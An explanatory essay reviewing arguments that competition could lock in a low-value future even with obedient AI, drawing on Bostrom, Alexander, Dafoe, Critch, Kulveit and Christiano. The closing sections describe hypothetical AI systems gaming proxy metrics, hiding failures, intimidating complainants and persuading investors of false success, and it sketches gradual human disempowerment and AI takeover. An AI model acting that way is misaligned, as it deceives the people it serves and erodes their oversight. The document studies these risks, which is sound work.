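# Whether competition could lock in a low-value future without misaligned AI

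## What is the worry, and how does it differ from AI takeover?

Writers on humanity's long-term future usually contrast a good outcome with two disasters, human extinction and a seizure of power by AI systems with aims of their own. A smaller body of work describes another way the future could go badly. Firms, states or AI systems compete, those that give up something valuable to gain an advantage get ahead, and eventually the world contains mostly agents and activities of little value. This can happen without a sudden catastrophe, and even if AI systems do roughly what their makers intend throughout. The result is a *low-value future*, meaning a lasting future that achieves only a small part of the good that was possible.

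Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016), an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, describes how automation could produce an economy that he calls "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless". His example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes that technology improves human life, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but nearly everyone involved wants the profit for some other reason. Then the company replaces the inventor with an algorithm that optimises battery design, the workers with robots and the chief executive with business software. Each change makes money. An investment fund run by an algorithm replaces the human shareholders, and the batteries now go into trucks that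 haul raw materials between other automated firms. If this happens everywhere, automated banks lend to automated companies that sell to other automated companies, and output keeps growing as new mines and factories open.

Nothing in this story so far has rebelled. The design algorithm designs better batteries and the business software runs the business well.

Alexander doubts his own story. He can imagine a closed loop in which one firm turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to get steel, each accepting the other's product as payment and expanding without any outside customer. But he expects such loops to form only by accident. The first companies had to sell to people, and the next ones to companies that sold to people, so demand should trace back to humans however long the chain becomes. He thinks the same is true of ownership, though he is less confident. Still,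 if a hundred layers of firms each serve the next one slightly wrongly, the last could be doing something no person wants. He also expects superintelligence to arrive before such an economy can form. The essay therefore shows what an empty but orderly economy would look like, but gives much weaker grounds for expecting one. If people still own the machines and the machines obey, the output ought to serve somebody, and anyone arguing for the worry has to explain why it would not.

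### Extinction, takeover and a poor outcome

Extinction kills everyone and, unless something worthwhile succeeds them, prevents everything they might have gone on to do. In an AI takeover, *misaligned AI* (AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend and would reject) gains so much power that humans can no longer correct it, and the future follows the AI's plan. Competition may instead produce a low-value future that no one planned.

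In most accounts of AI risk, someone misuses a system or a developer fails to prevent an accident. The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in *AI Governance* (2020) that some harms have no such person behind them, and he calls these structural risks. His example is the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg warfare, strategic bombing and climate change. It is hard to name an individual or group whose better behaviour would have averted these harms. Dafoe argues for working on both structural risks and the risk from a single superintelligent system.

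Technical alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend, would not remove this kind of risk. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, separates two handicaps a well-meaning AI developer might have. One is the extra effort of pointing an AI at good aims, which alignment research tries to reduce. The other comes from the aims themselves, so even perfect alignment would not remove it. An AI that faithfully refuses to lie, or uses resources to protect the weak, may fall behind a rival that does neither.

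Some scenarios are hard to classify as either competition or AI takeover. In Andrew Critch's 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, companies automate under competitive pressure until they form a self-sufficient network, which gradually uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need. Competition drives the process, but it ends in human extinction, and the companies' real objectives are encoded in networks of parameters that no one fully understands. A critic can fairly answer that these systems were misaligned all along, since the companies' shareholders did not want to die. The harder test for the worry is whether the future could still turn out poor if the systems really did serve their owners.

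Extinction raises a similar difficulty. Rivalry between states keeps nuclear arsenals in existence, so a nuclear war that killed everyone would also be partly a product of competition. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Center for the Governance of AI, Guive Assadi sets such endings aside. He asks how likely uncontrolled competition is to continue if humanity does not die out soon, and he lowers the overall probability to allow for extinction or an AI takeover happening first.

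### Two meanings of "mediocre"

*Mediocre AI* here means AI that is neither hostile nor disobedient, but whose existence and products contain little of what matters. Such AI can be highly competent, as the software in the battery company is.

The phrase covers two different complaints. One is that the AI systems themselves lack value, because they have no conscious experience or have experience without joy. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines an advanced society full of intricate, intelligent structures but with nobody inside whose welfare counts, which he describes as "uninhabited". He thinks replacing biological humans with machines would be no loss in itself if the machines were conscious and their lives went well.

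On the other reading, the problem is that the systems direct resources to poor ends, whatever their inner lives are like. The loop of steel and mining robots is the extreme case, but the problem can also arise with human customers. Alexander imagines an economy that spreads across the galaxy while still serving the same few billion people, and ends up delivering glacier water from Pluto because the rich have run out of other things to want.

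One of these complaints can apply without the other. If unconscious machines kept a large population of people healthy, free and happy, the first complaint would apply but not the second, and little would be lost, because the value is in the people. Contented digital workers who built factories for the sake of more factories would waste a great deal, yet their contentment might be worth something, possibly a lot if there were trillions of them. How bad a future is therefore depends partly on unsettled questions about consciousness and partly on moral views. Carlsmith works from a list of things people commonly value, including pleasure, beauty, leisure, concern for the weak and the prevention of suffering, without trying to define goodness. He asks readers to grant only that power is different from all of these.

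### Competition, selection and fitness

Carlsmith uses the term "competition" just as loosely, and illustrates it with war, evolution and rivalry between firms. In these examples, the competitors often want something scarce and differ in ways that affect who gets it, and luck does not decide everything. Winning also tends to leave the victor with more to use in the next contest.

*Selection* is the change in a population that occurs when some types grow faster than others, whether or not anyone intends it. If firms that automate their management expand and firms that keep human managers shrink, the typical firm will end up with automated management even if no manager changes their mind. Imitation speeds this up. Dafoe told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that once one group adopts an advantageous practice, the others eventually have to adopt it too or lose their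 resources to the fitter group.

*Fitness* is the rate at which a type of agent, system or institution gains copies, resources or influence relative to others. It does not measure merit, and it depends on the environment. A trait that helps a firm under one set of laws may ruin it under another.

Small differences in fitness matter because they compound. If two groups of firms start at the same size and one grows by 2.1 per cent a year while the other grows by 2 per cent, the faster group will be about 2.7 times as large after a thousand years and roughly 18,000 times as large after ten thousand. No economy could physically grow at those rates for so long, but the ratio between the groups' shares of a fixed total would change by the same amount if the gap in relative growth persisted. It may not persist, because a change in technology or law can reverse an advantage long before it has compounded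 this far, and an agreement can remove it.

Assadi thinks fitness and goodness probably correlate to some degree, since evolution produced much of the present world, which contains many good things. But he finds it strange to assume that the correlation is perfect. If the best possible future is far better than a merely decent one, even a modest mismatch between what spreads and what is good could mean losing a great deal of value.

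A bad period is temporary unless something makes it last. *Lock-in* is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes are likely. Assadi describes two ways competition could cause it. Technology might stop advancing, so that whatever practices win at that level keep winning. Or competition might change what decision-makers want, in which case a later chance to choose freely would come too late, because the people or machines choosing would already have the altered values.

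### Labour, values and the things valued

Much public worry about AI concerns jobs, but machines could do all the work without inheriting the future. Carlsmith explains why by distinguishing labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. In his example, parents hire a security guard to protect their children. The guard supplies the labour, the parents' care for their children directs it, and the children are what the parents value.

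One person often supplies labour, directs it by their own wishes and benefits from the result, as when someone works to pay for their own food. With AI, these roles could separate completely. Carlsmith thinks that once AI can do what humans do, and technology nears its limits, biological humans will be unable to compete at almost any kind of work. He is impatient with the reply that people will always want human priests and poets, because it assumes the customers are humans who can still pay.

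But people who can't compete as workers could still shape the future. The children in the example can be safe even though they contribute nothing to their own protection and would make hopeless guards. Similarly, each person might have an AI system that earns money and handles conflicts on their behalf, then gives them the resources to use as they like. Human work would be worthless in the market, but human wishes would still decide what the economy produced. This is also why the guard's own inner life matters less than the word "mediocre" might first suggest. A guard who feels nothing would be a tragedy if guards were nearly all that existed, but not if the children flourished.

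Carlsmith finds the picture odd and probably too neat, since real minds do not keep their values separate from their working skills. The picture also depends on humans continuing to direct the machines. Another difficulty is that, in the guard example, a household with no children can spend everything on guards. If households fight over territory, caring about something besides fighting may become a disadvantage. Carlsmith's extreme version of the childless household is an agent with *locust-like values*, which wants growth and resource consumption for their own sake.

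### A change that few people chose

Assadi's main historical example is the spread of farming. Farming produced more food per area of land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support larger populations. As they grew, they came into conflict with foragers over land, and the larger side tended to win. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone in the world became a farmer.

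Yet early farmers were more malnourished and more diseased than the foragers they displaced. Jared Diamond, a popular writer on human prehistory, called agriculture "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi objects to the word "mistake", because nobody made the decision. Stone Age people could not meet across continents and agree to stay foragers, and any band that alone refused to farm risked losing its land. As an exception, he notes that foraging survived on some remote islands, such as the Andamans in the Indian Ocean, for as long as farmers lacked the ships to reach them.

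Assadi offers the competitive account as a plausible reading of the archaeological and genetic record. If it is right, competition has already transformed human life across the planet, probably against the wishes of the people living through it. The example does not show that such changes end badly or are permanent. The farmers' descendants built industrial economies in which average income is far above subsistence, and industry transformed the farming way of life in turn. Assadi also concedes that modern societies keep many practices that seem to make them less competitive. His example is that many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer.

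Assadi builds his central concept from cases like farming. An *evolutionary future* is one in which competition between actors pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The definition excludes a compromise that leaves every party a little dissatisfied, because the parties could have bargained their way to it. It also excludes competition that someone sets up on purpose, such as an election or a regulated market. An evolutionary future might still turn out to be good.

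Dafoe calls this worry *value erosion*. A familiar fear about AI races is that developers who are afraid of losing will cut corners on safety. Dafoe observes that the same reasoning applies to any human value that makes its holders less competitive, because intense competition gives decision-makers a reason to sacrifice it. He names privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly as present-day candidates. Over a longer period, he fears the spread of countries, companies or autonomous AIs that lock in bad values. Assadi uses the term to mean that competitive pressure permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential. This includes futures that have some value but fall far short of what was possible. A world government that made a poor choice and stuck to it would also produce a low-value future, but this would not be value erosion because competition would not be the cause.

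The idea has developed over nearly three decades. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) argued in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* that selection could eventually determine how settlers behave at the frontier of space, whatever the first settlers preferred. Bostrom (2004) applied the argument to minds, asking whether evolution would preserve the kinds of being and activity that people care about. Alexander (2014) generalized the mechanism in *Meditations on Moloch*, arguing that a contest for any one thing rewards whoever sacrifices other values to get it. Dafoe coined the term "value erosion" and explained in a 2020 essay how competition can erode any human value that reduces performance, not only safety. Assadi then asked what could prevent this and identified three candidates: world government, strong coordination among many powers, and a strong advantage for defenders over attackers. In a 2025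 talk, Carlsmith asked whether good values would still be at a disadvantage if alignment succeeded and human labour no longer mattered.

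## Why might competition favour minds that lack what we value?

Bostrom's 2004 paper describes two ways evolution could strip the world of value. He does not predict that this will happen, but he argues that nobody has strong grounds for ruling it out, since past progress does not guarantee further progress. He sets aside sudden catastrophes and decay, and in both of his scenarios minds and organisations keep becoming more complex and capable.

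### The mindless outsourcers

The first scenario depends on *mind uploading*, a hypothetical technique for scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer. Some people upload and make many copies of themselves. Researchers also learn to isolate mental faculties, such as arithmetic, and connect them to faculties from other minds. Modules of this kind that are built to a common standard spread because they can work with more of the other modules, which makes them more productive.

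Uploads then begin to outsource tasks they used to do themselves. An upload might rent an arithmetic module to do its accounts, then a professional language module to put its thoughts into words. Eventually it hands its personal decisions to an executive module that scans its goals and manages its affairs. Bostrom compares the uploads that keep their own faculties to people who enjoy knitting their own cardigans. These uploads are less efficient, and over time the ones that outsource outcompete them.

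An upload that rents a module to do its arithmetic is presumably still a person. But if uploads keep replacing their own functions this way, at some point the remaining parts no longer make up a person, leaving a network of specialised modules that trade with one another. This happens without anyone deciding to stop being conscious. Bostrom likens the network to a corporation, which people generally value only for what it does for human beings, and a single module to a piece of brain tissue, which a surgeon can remove without wronging the tissue. If nothing at either level is conscious, the result is the "uninhabited" society described earlier.

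The scenario assumes that a mind split into separate modules works better than a whole one. Bostrom concedes that this may be false. A mathematics module might have to fit a particular language module, and both might have to fit the executive module. The efficient unit would then be about the size of a human mind. Economists have long studied why firms do some work in-house instead of buying it, and similar reasons could favour keeping minds whole. But Bostrom argues that human-type minds may be the best design only under the limits of human neurons. Once engineers can copy modules at will and link them at high speed, the best design may be quite different. This leaves the scenario possible but gives little idea of how likely it is.

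The argument also assumes that a mind can lose consciousness without losing competence. Carlsmith imagines a demanding employer who cuts holidays to the minimum that keeps staff productive, and then imagines competition cutting consciousness in the same way. But he thinks it is an open question whether every intelligent agent that can model itself and the world is conscious. If so, competition between such agents would not remove consciousness.

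### All work and no fun

In Bostrom's second scenario, the workers stay conscious but no longer do anything for its own sake. He lists humour, love, games, art, dancing, friendship and parenting among the activities that arguably give human life much of its meaning. People enjoy these things because the dispositions behind them were useful to their ancestors. In a different environment, the fittest agent might be one that does drab work without pause to make tiny improvements in some measure of output.

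Employers would not need mutation to produce such workers, because people already differ in how much they care about leisure. The economist Bryan Caplan made this point on Econlib (2016) about *The Age of Em*, Hanson's book on an economy of uploaded minds. Hanson expects employers to copy only a tiny, carefully chosen sample of humans, and predicts that the copies will behave much as humans do. Caplan asks why the sample would not consist mostly of the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. If he is right, most of the selection would happen when employers first chose whom to copy.

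Selection for hard work doesn't determine whether minds enjoy the work. Assadi suggests that digital minds might evolve greater focus and commitment, and mentions both more joy in their work and more fear of doing it badly. Either could raise output, though a population that worked in fear might be worse than no population at all. Bostrom claims only that the world would be much poorer than it could have been.

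Bostrom uses the term *eudaemonic agents* for agents that remain conscious and still pursue some things for their own sake. The obvious objection to both scenarios is that humans are such agents, and they currently run the world and are doing rather well.

### Why present comfort may not last

Bostrom answers that humans are in an *evolutionary disequilibrium*, meaning that their desires suit an environment that no longer exists. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could. Few men do, because people evolved to want sex and to care for children, and those desires were enough to produce descendants before reliable contraception. If technology and society stayed as they are now for long enough, Bostrom expects that people would evolve a direct wish for descendants or a strong aversion to birth control.

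Culture could produce the same change faster. Bostrom cites the Hutterites, a Christian sect that opposes birth control, whose women had nine children on average when researchers studied them in the 1950s. But high fertility spreads a way of life only if the children keep to it. In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander cites an admission by Quiverfull, a Christian movement that encourages very large families, that about 80 per cent of very religious children leave the church as adults. So selection on human values may be slow and imperfect, but that is little comfort if copying replaces birth, because a copy starts with all of the original's values.

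Copying would also change incomes. Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population, as it has for about two centuries. Before that, according to Malthusian theory, any gain in income led to more surviving children, until income fell back to *subsistence*, the level that just keeps people alive and reproducing. Bostrom attributes the escape from this pattern to people wanting fewer children than they could support and to the slowness of human reproduction. A couple can have roughly one child a year, and the child takes about 15 years to mature. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would already be an adult. Bostrom suggests that the number of uploads could double in days or less.

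No plausible economy grows as fast as uploads could copy themselves, so a state that guaranteed every upload a minimum income and let uploads copy freely would soon go bankrupt. Settling space would only delay this, because even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light gains resources only as a power of time, while the number of uploads would grow exponentially.

Bostrom relies on Hanson (1994) for the economics. *If Uploads Come First* follows a single worker, an uploaded contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would start without her possessions, her spouse or her job, and would live on its earnings. She agrees if the copy's wages would make its life worth living. If wages are well above that level, the copy could borrow the price of its own hardware and still be glad to exist. So she keeps making copies until the wage for contract lawyers falls close to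 the lowest she would accept. Even if most uploads refused to do this, a few willing lawyers could supply the whole market. Many of the other lawyers lose their jobs, and copies of her make up a large share of the profession.

Hanson acknowledges some limits: abilities vary, every new worker has to learn the job, and a trade that depends on originality may suffer if its members all think alike. Governments may also forbid copying. Still, his argument requires only a few willing people, whereas most arguments about population depend on a change in what the average person wants.

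Incomes could fall without any uploads at all. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes the case for artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI that can replace human workers in every task. In a version of his model, output is

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c,

where A is the level of technology, L is labour (human and AI together), K is capital, W is land or some other resource that nobody can make more of, and the exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market the wage equals the extra output from one more worker. If labour and capital both grow by a factor g while land and technology stay fixed, that wage changes by a factor of g^(−c). Suppose c is 0.1, so that land matters only slightly. A thousandfold increase in workers and machines then cuts the wage in half.

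Barnett thinks better technology may offset the fall in wages for many years, but he doubts it can do so forever. Productivity growth of even 1 per cent a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, wages fall towards the cost of keeping a worker running. For humans that cost includes food, and if wages drop below it, people die and labour becomes scarcer. AI workers might run on less, so wages could keep falling below what a human needs to eat. Barnett puts the chance of wages falling that low at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

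He also stresses that welfare doesn't depend only on wages, because people can live on dividends, state benefits or charity. In Bostrom's argument, subsistence threatens art and play because an agent that earns just enough to exist has nothing to spare for them. But an agent with property can afford them whatever happens to wages, so long as it keeps the property.

### Could display save art and play?

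Disequilibrium cannot explain all the apparently useless things people do. Humans joked and decorated themselves tens of thousands of years ago, when their desires presumably suited their surroundings. A common evolutionary explanation is that such behaviour is a *costly signal*, a display that is hard to fake and so reveals a hidden quality. Only a healthy peacock can grow an extravagant tail, so peahens that prefer such tails get healthy mates. If poetry and parties also reveal hidden qualities in humans, competition might preserve them, or even conscious minds, as signals.

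Bostrom can't rule this out, but he gives three reasons to doubt it. First, many displays in nature serve to attract mates, which uploads would not need. Second, advanced minds might have ways to prove their qualities that use fewer resources. Bank lenders already look at borrowers' accounts and largely ignore their watches, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would make most display pointless. Third, display can survive without being valuable. In Bostrom's comparison, future minds' signals might be as lovely as a nightingale's song or closer to a toad's croak. At potlatch ceremonies among the Kwakiutl of north-western America, rival chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of wealth.

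The point about auditing seems the most damaging, because it applies to any use of display, not only to courtship. But it assumes that minds will be easy to inspect and that inspectors will be honest. Where either assumption fails, there would still be some demand for signals that are hard to fake.

### A small difference in growth

Spending on art or friendship slightly slows an agent's growth, and the difference compounds over time. Suppose there are two types of agent. Growers reinvest everything and expand by 10 per cent each period. Spenders earn the same return but spend a tenth of it on things they value for their own sake, so they expand by 9 per cent. The spenders begin with 99 per cent of all resources. After t periods, the ratio of their holdings to the growers' is 99 × (1.09/1.10)^t.

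| Periods elapsed | Spenders' share of all resources | Spenders' holdings, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1 |
| 250 | 91% | about 2 × 10^9 |
| 503 | 50% | about 7 × 10^18 |
| 750 | 9.5% | about 1 × 10^28 |
| 1,006 | 1% | about 4 × 10^37 |

Little seems to change for a long time, and a quarter of the way through, the spenders still own nine-tenths of everything. Making the growers rarer at the start doesn't delay them much. If they began with a ten-thousandth of the resources instead of a hundredth, they would reach half only about 505 periods later. The calendar time depends on the length of a period. If a period is a year, the spenders lose their majority after five centuries. At 10 per cent a period, the growers' holdings double in a little over seven periods, so if they could double every week, as Bostrom's uploads perhaps could, the spenders would lose their majority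 in less than a year and a half.

Bostrom distinguishes two senses of "outcompeted". In the usual biological sense, the fitter type gradually takes the other's resources until the other dies out. In the second sense, eudaemonic agents survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but their share of the population and of the wealth shrinks. The spenders in the example lose only in the second sense, because nobody takes anything from them and they end up with far more to spend on art and friendship than they started with.

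In another post on Econlib, Caplan describes a similar future on which he and Hanson largely agree. Humans go on consuming far more than they need to survive, while intelligent machines that vastly outnumber them earn only their upkeep. Caplan evidently finds this less alarming than Hanson's wording suggests. Bostrom would still call it a disaster if the machines' lives had little value, because they would use matter and energy that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. His verdict depends on counting unrealised good as a loss, so a reader who cares mainly about the people who already exist may reasonably side with Caplan.

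The example rests on three assumptions, all of them disputable.

*The growth rates stay constant.* Even without a change in technology or law, spending on friendship or curiosity could pay for itself. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) that human values came out of harsh competition, which suggests that such traits may be less of a handicap than the example assumes.

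The table assumes that resources have no ceiling, but its last column is physically impossible, and Barnett's calculation shows that any steady growth rate eventually becomes so. A ceiling could help the spenders or ruin them. If everything already has an owner and property is easy to defend, each side keeps the share it has already acquired. Arguments about a race to settle space, and about whether attack or defence is easier there, therefore matter a great deal to the outcome. If owners cannot protect what they have, the growers can expand only by taking from the spenders, and being outcompeted in the second sense leads to being outcompeted in the first. Bostrom doubts that eudaemonic agents could hold off fitter rivals indefinitely.

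This argument assumes that neither side changes its strategy. But the spenders could foresee that the growers would overtake them, and reinvest everything until the contest was over. Carlsmith gives the example of a utilitarian competing with an AI that wants only paperclips. The two can behave identically until they use the resources they have gathered. If they do, neither grows faster than the other. The spenders could also use their early majority to tax or restrict the growers. Bostrom favours a similar remedy, but thinks it would work only under a single worldwide authority.

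### Any contest, any value

Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* makes the argument without uploads. Moloch, a name he takes from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, is whatever keeps a system going when everybody in it hates the result. In one of his examples, a few clever rats arrive on an island full of food and spend their spare time on art. They breed until the island holds ten thousand rats and can feed no more. One sect then gives up art to spend longer looking for food. Slightly fewer of its members die in each generation, until eventually no rat makes art and any sect that tries to revive it dies out.

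In a contest for one thing, those who sacrifice something else to get more of it generally do well, and the rest must do the same or disappear. Once everyone has made the sacrifice, their relative positions are roughly unchanged, but they have lost what they gave up. Alexander applies this to clothing firms that would like to pay better wages and to countries that spend on weapons because their neighbours do. Another of his examples is families who take a second job to outbid each other for houses near good schools and end up with the same houses and less time.

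None of this needs a new kind of mind, or even a change in anyone's values. That makes the argument much broader than Bostrom's, but it also raises the question of why life is not already unbearable. Alexander names four things that hold the process back:

- Surplus resources. While there is more than enough to go round, people can afford waste.
- Physical limits. Even the cruellest slave owner had to let his workers eat and sleep.
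- The need to please people. A coffee plantation must satisfy its customers and attract workers, so competition pushes it to serve some human wishes.
- Coordination, through laws, customs or agreements with some means of enforcement.

He expects technology to weaken the first three. Copying uses up any surplus, drugs or machines get round the body's limits, and once robots pick coffee, profit no longer depends on what the pickers want. Technology could make coordination easier, but he fears it will also produce systems that no authority can control.

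The argument is broad, and Carlsmith complains that the essay does not adequately separate two problems. The first is *negative-sum dynamics*, such as an arms race in which every country would prefer that all of them spent less. These dynamics are hard to stop in practice, but no one wants them, and an enforceable agreement would benefit everyone. The second problem arises when competition replaces the losers with agents who do not miss what was lost, so the survivors have no shared interest in recovering it. A rat that never cared for art has nothing to gain from an agreement to bring it back, and the same is true of an upload that likes drudgery.

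*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, an essay on the blog Nintil, traces Alexander's pessimism to an apparent assumption that everyone behaves entirely selfishly, and argues that niceness can win if people are only, say, 95 per cent selfish. A little goodwill may well sustain an agreement among people who all want one, but it would help the rats less, because selection would wear down their goodwill too if generous rats left fewer descendants.

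### What constraints have been protecting

Kaj Sotala's 2012 essay *Technology will destroy human nature* centres its argument on physical limits. He begins with a 1967 experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman, who put RNA from a virus in a dish with the raw materials it needed to copy itself, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and repeated the process. The RNA no longer had to make a protein coat or infect anything, so the strands that copied fastest took over. By Sotala's account, the RNA shrank from 4,500 units to 220 over 74 generations. Fish in dark caves lose their eyes for a similar reason, because eyes use energy and no longer help the fish obtain it.

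Sotala thinks that human nature occupies a small region in a large space of possible minds, and that people stay there mostly because they are unable to leave. They cannot merge their minds, rewrite their desires, hand their thinking to outside programs or copy the best workers. Each of these limits makes some familiar part of human life useful or at least unavoidable. People might still be recognisably human without one of them, but if technology removes enough, Sotala expects selection to favour minds, or mere replicators, that most people would not value as human. He includes Bostrom's two scenarios as special cases, but doubts that Bostrom's remedy would work.

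Some of the changes he fears would not win a competition. He describes a person who has a bad day, adjusts their brain to feel slightly better, and continues by small steps until they are permanently blissful and do only the minimum needed to survive. A mind that gave in to this temptation would presumably lose to one that kept working. The RNA is also an imperfect model. It could become so simple because Spiegelman supplied everything else it needed, whereas minds competing in an economy would have to provide for themselves and remain capable of a great deal, as Bostrom's scenarios assume. The blind cave fish is a better comparison, since it still has to find food and avoid being eaten, and it lost only what had stopped being useful.

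## How could AI that does what its owners want still lead to a poor future?

Several writers on AI fear that people could gradually lose their influence over firms, governments and culture, because once machines can do the work, keeping people involved costs money and brings little benefit. These accounts start from the kind of AI that companies already sell and don't depend on uploaded minds.

### What customers pay for

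People use "aligned" to mean different things. An AI aligned to *task preferences* does the jobs its users give it, in the way they like. A more ambitious developer might try to align it to human values in general, or to the values people would hold after long reflection. Commercial pressure favours aligning AI to task preferences. A developer can collect examples of good poems and working code, ask people which they prefer, and train a model on the answers, but nobody has a comparable dataset for creating a just society. A company that buys an AI system also mostly wants it to raise profits.

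An AI that does what its owners want could be honest and helpful, without seeking power, and still never raise the most important moral questions. Most medieval Europeans would have condemned homosexuality, though some might have changed their minds after enough thought. AI assistants that drafted their letters and managed their estates would have given them no reason to reconsider. Future people might likewise create digital minds that suffer, or spread wild animal suffering to other planets, because no one asked their AI to prevent it.

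This argument shows only that useful AI won't produce a good future unless someone asks it to. People who grew rich on obedient machines could ask them to study ethics or protect digital workers, and some surely would. A pessimist has to explain why such requests would be rare or have little effect. Rivals who don't make them might grow faster, or the people who would make them might lose their influence.

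### Institutions that no longer need people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence in this way in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which also appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They start from the reasons institutions have had to treat people tolerably well, even when nobody in charge is kind. Employers need workers. Governments that depend on taxes from their citizens' labour have a reason to keep those citizens productive and give them some representation. A culture that left its members unable to work or raise children would not last, because it relies on them to pass it on.

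If AI removes the need for human workers, firms stop hiring, and people can no longer influence the economy by offering or withholding their work. Governments come to get most of their revenue from AI companies' profits. AI writes more of the news, songs and arguments, and an ideology can keep spreading even if it ruins the people who believe it.

Institutions could refuse to hand decisions to AI, but they would be at a competitive disadvantage. A firm whose managers read every contract signs fewer contracts than a rival that lets software negotiate. Politicians who draft laws themselves work more slowly than those who ask an AI what to pass and how to word it. Officials may eventually regard human judgement as a delay or a security risk.

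Each of these changes also makes the others easier. Wealthy automated industries can press governments for looser rules. Governments that no longer depend on workers can use AI to shape what citizens believe, which makes it harder for citizens to organise against them. And if people come to admire those who hand their decisions to machines, anyone in business or politics who declines to do so will look foolish as well as slow.

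Every AI system may be doing its job while this happens. The company's software earns profits, the tax agency's software collects revenue, and the studio's software makes shows that people choose to watch. People can still lose influence overall, because no system has been told to preserve it and no single firm or ministry could preserve it by giving that order. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is therefore not enough. They also admit that no one has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. They think it could end in extinction, because human flourishing uses a large share of the world's resources and people without influence could not defend their claim to them.

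*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart in which AI takes over jobs until people cannot afford to survive. Taxes or dividends could prevent that outcome, but people without economic importance might not keep enough political power to secure the taxes. This possibility makes the argument harder to answer than one about wages alone.

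Another weak point is timing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this literature, points out that its scenarios share the assumption that AI keeps improving without interruption as it gradually displaces people. But an economy shedding its workers might run into financial crises or revolts, and either could cut off the investment that AI progress needs.

### Firms that trade mainly with each other

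Critch's 2021 essay contains the most detailed business version of the story. He calls its self-sufficient network of companies a "production web" and tells the story several times, changing the order of the steps but not the ending. In one version, software that advises managers ends up replacing them, and engineers are replaced later. In another, coding software comes first. In some versions the companies abandon human-run banks for being too slow, while in others the banks automate to keep up.

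Critch compares the economy to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, she soon catches up, and the person at the front may change several times, but the group still gets there. Competition keeps the economy moving toward automation in a similar way, because when one firm slows down its automation, customers go to a firm that didn't. So Critch doubts that shutting down or fixing a particular company would help much. He would rather see the competitive pressure itself reduced to a tolerable level.

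For a long time, hardly anyone in the story has reason to complain. Workers get generous severance packages, and goods become cheap and plentiful. This abundance makes the companies hard to sue, because antitrust policy is based mainly on harm to consumers, who are doing well. Some governments demand detailed reports on how the companies' spending benefits society. Countries that demand less attract the companies and boom, and eventually the stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Board members can no longer tell whether their firms are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. When citizens call for a shutdown, governments could impose one only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

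Until late in the story, the management software runs the companies and the banks clear payments as their owners intended. Control fails in regulation, because each government can still give orders but would lose too much by being strict alone. It also fails inside the companies, through the misalignment noted earlier, and the extinction at the end seems to depend on that. Without the misalignment, the story describes a world of very productive firms that no country dares to restrain. That future could still be poor, but Critch has not shown that it would be lethal.

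One admiring reviewer of the essay also questioned Critch's assumption that a large part of the economy always adopts the most efficient method available, since big companies can stay inefficient for years and customers sometimes rebel. This matters for all of these accounts because, if inefficiency persists, people can go on paying for human involvement that isn't strictly profitable.

### Getting what can be measured

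In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that training by trial and error works best when someone can quickly measure success. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, and researchers have since trained language models to persuade audiences in much the same way. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder, because the campaign has no quick way to test whether it has succeeded.

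Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap. Institutions will use measures that stand in for what they care about, such as profit in place of value to customers, or reported crime in place of safety. At first the measure and the real goal improve together. Later, companies find that manipulating customers pays better than serving them, and police software keeps complaints down by hiding failures and intimidating people who complain. Investors still own profitable shares, but when they try to use the money to change the world, their advisers persuade them that they have succeeded when they haven't.

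People notice some of these problems and improve the measures. But as the system becomes more complicated, they also hand that work to machines, which optimize for a measure of their own. A state that pauses to fix the problems falls behind economically and militarily. In Christiano's scenario, people never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really do get richer for a while.

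A milder version exists already. Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, describes CompStat, a system American police departments use to track crime, which affects officers' pay and promotion. One year New York's reported crime rate was down by 80 per cent, while officers told interviewers that the real fall was about 40 per cent. Clarke takes these figures from a podcast, so they should be treated with some caution. Officers gamed the measure, but crime fell a great deal even by the lower figure, and the gaming came to light. Clarke adds that constant pressure to publish distorts academics' work, yet the academic system may still do more good than harm.

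In this story, each AI system pursues the target someone gave it, and the problem is that the target differs from what that person meant. Christiano counts this as a failure of alignment, and he thinks developers will more likely than not solve that problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. But sometimes the target is exactly what the owner wants. If a company wants profit and its AI earns it by making customers addicted, the AI is aligned with the company but harms the customers. Clarke suspects that the whole drift could happen even with alignment solved, though he leaves the argument for another time.

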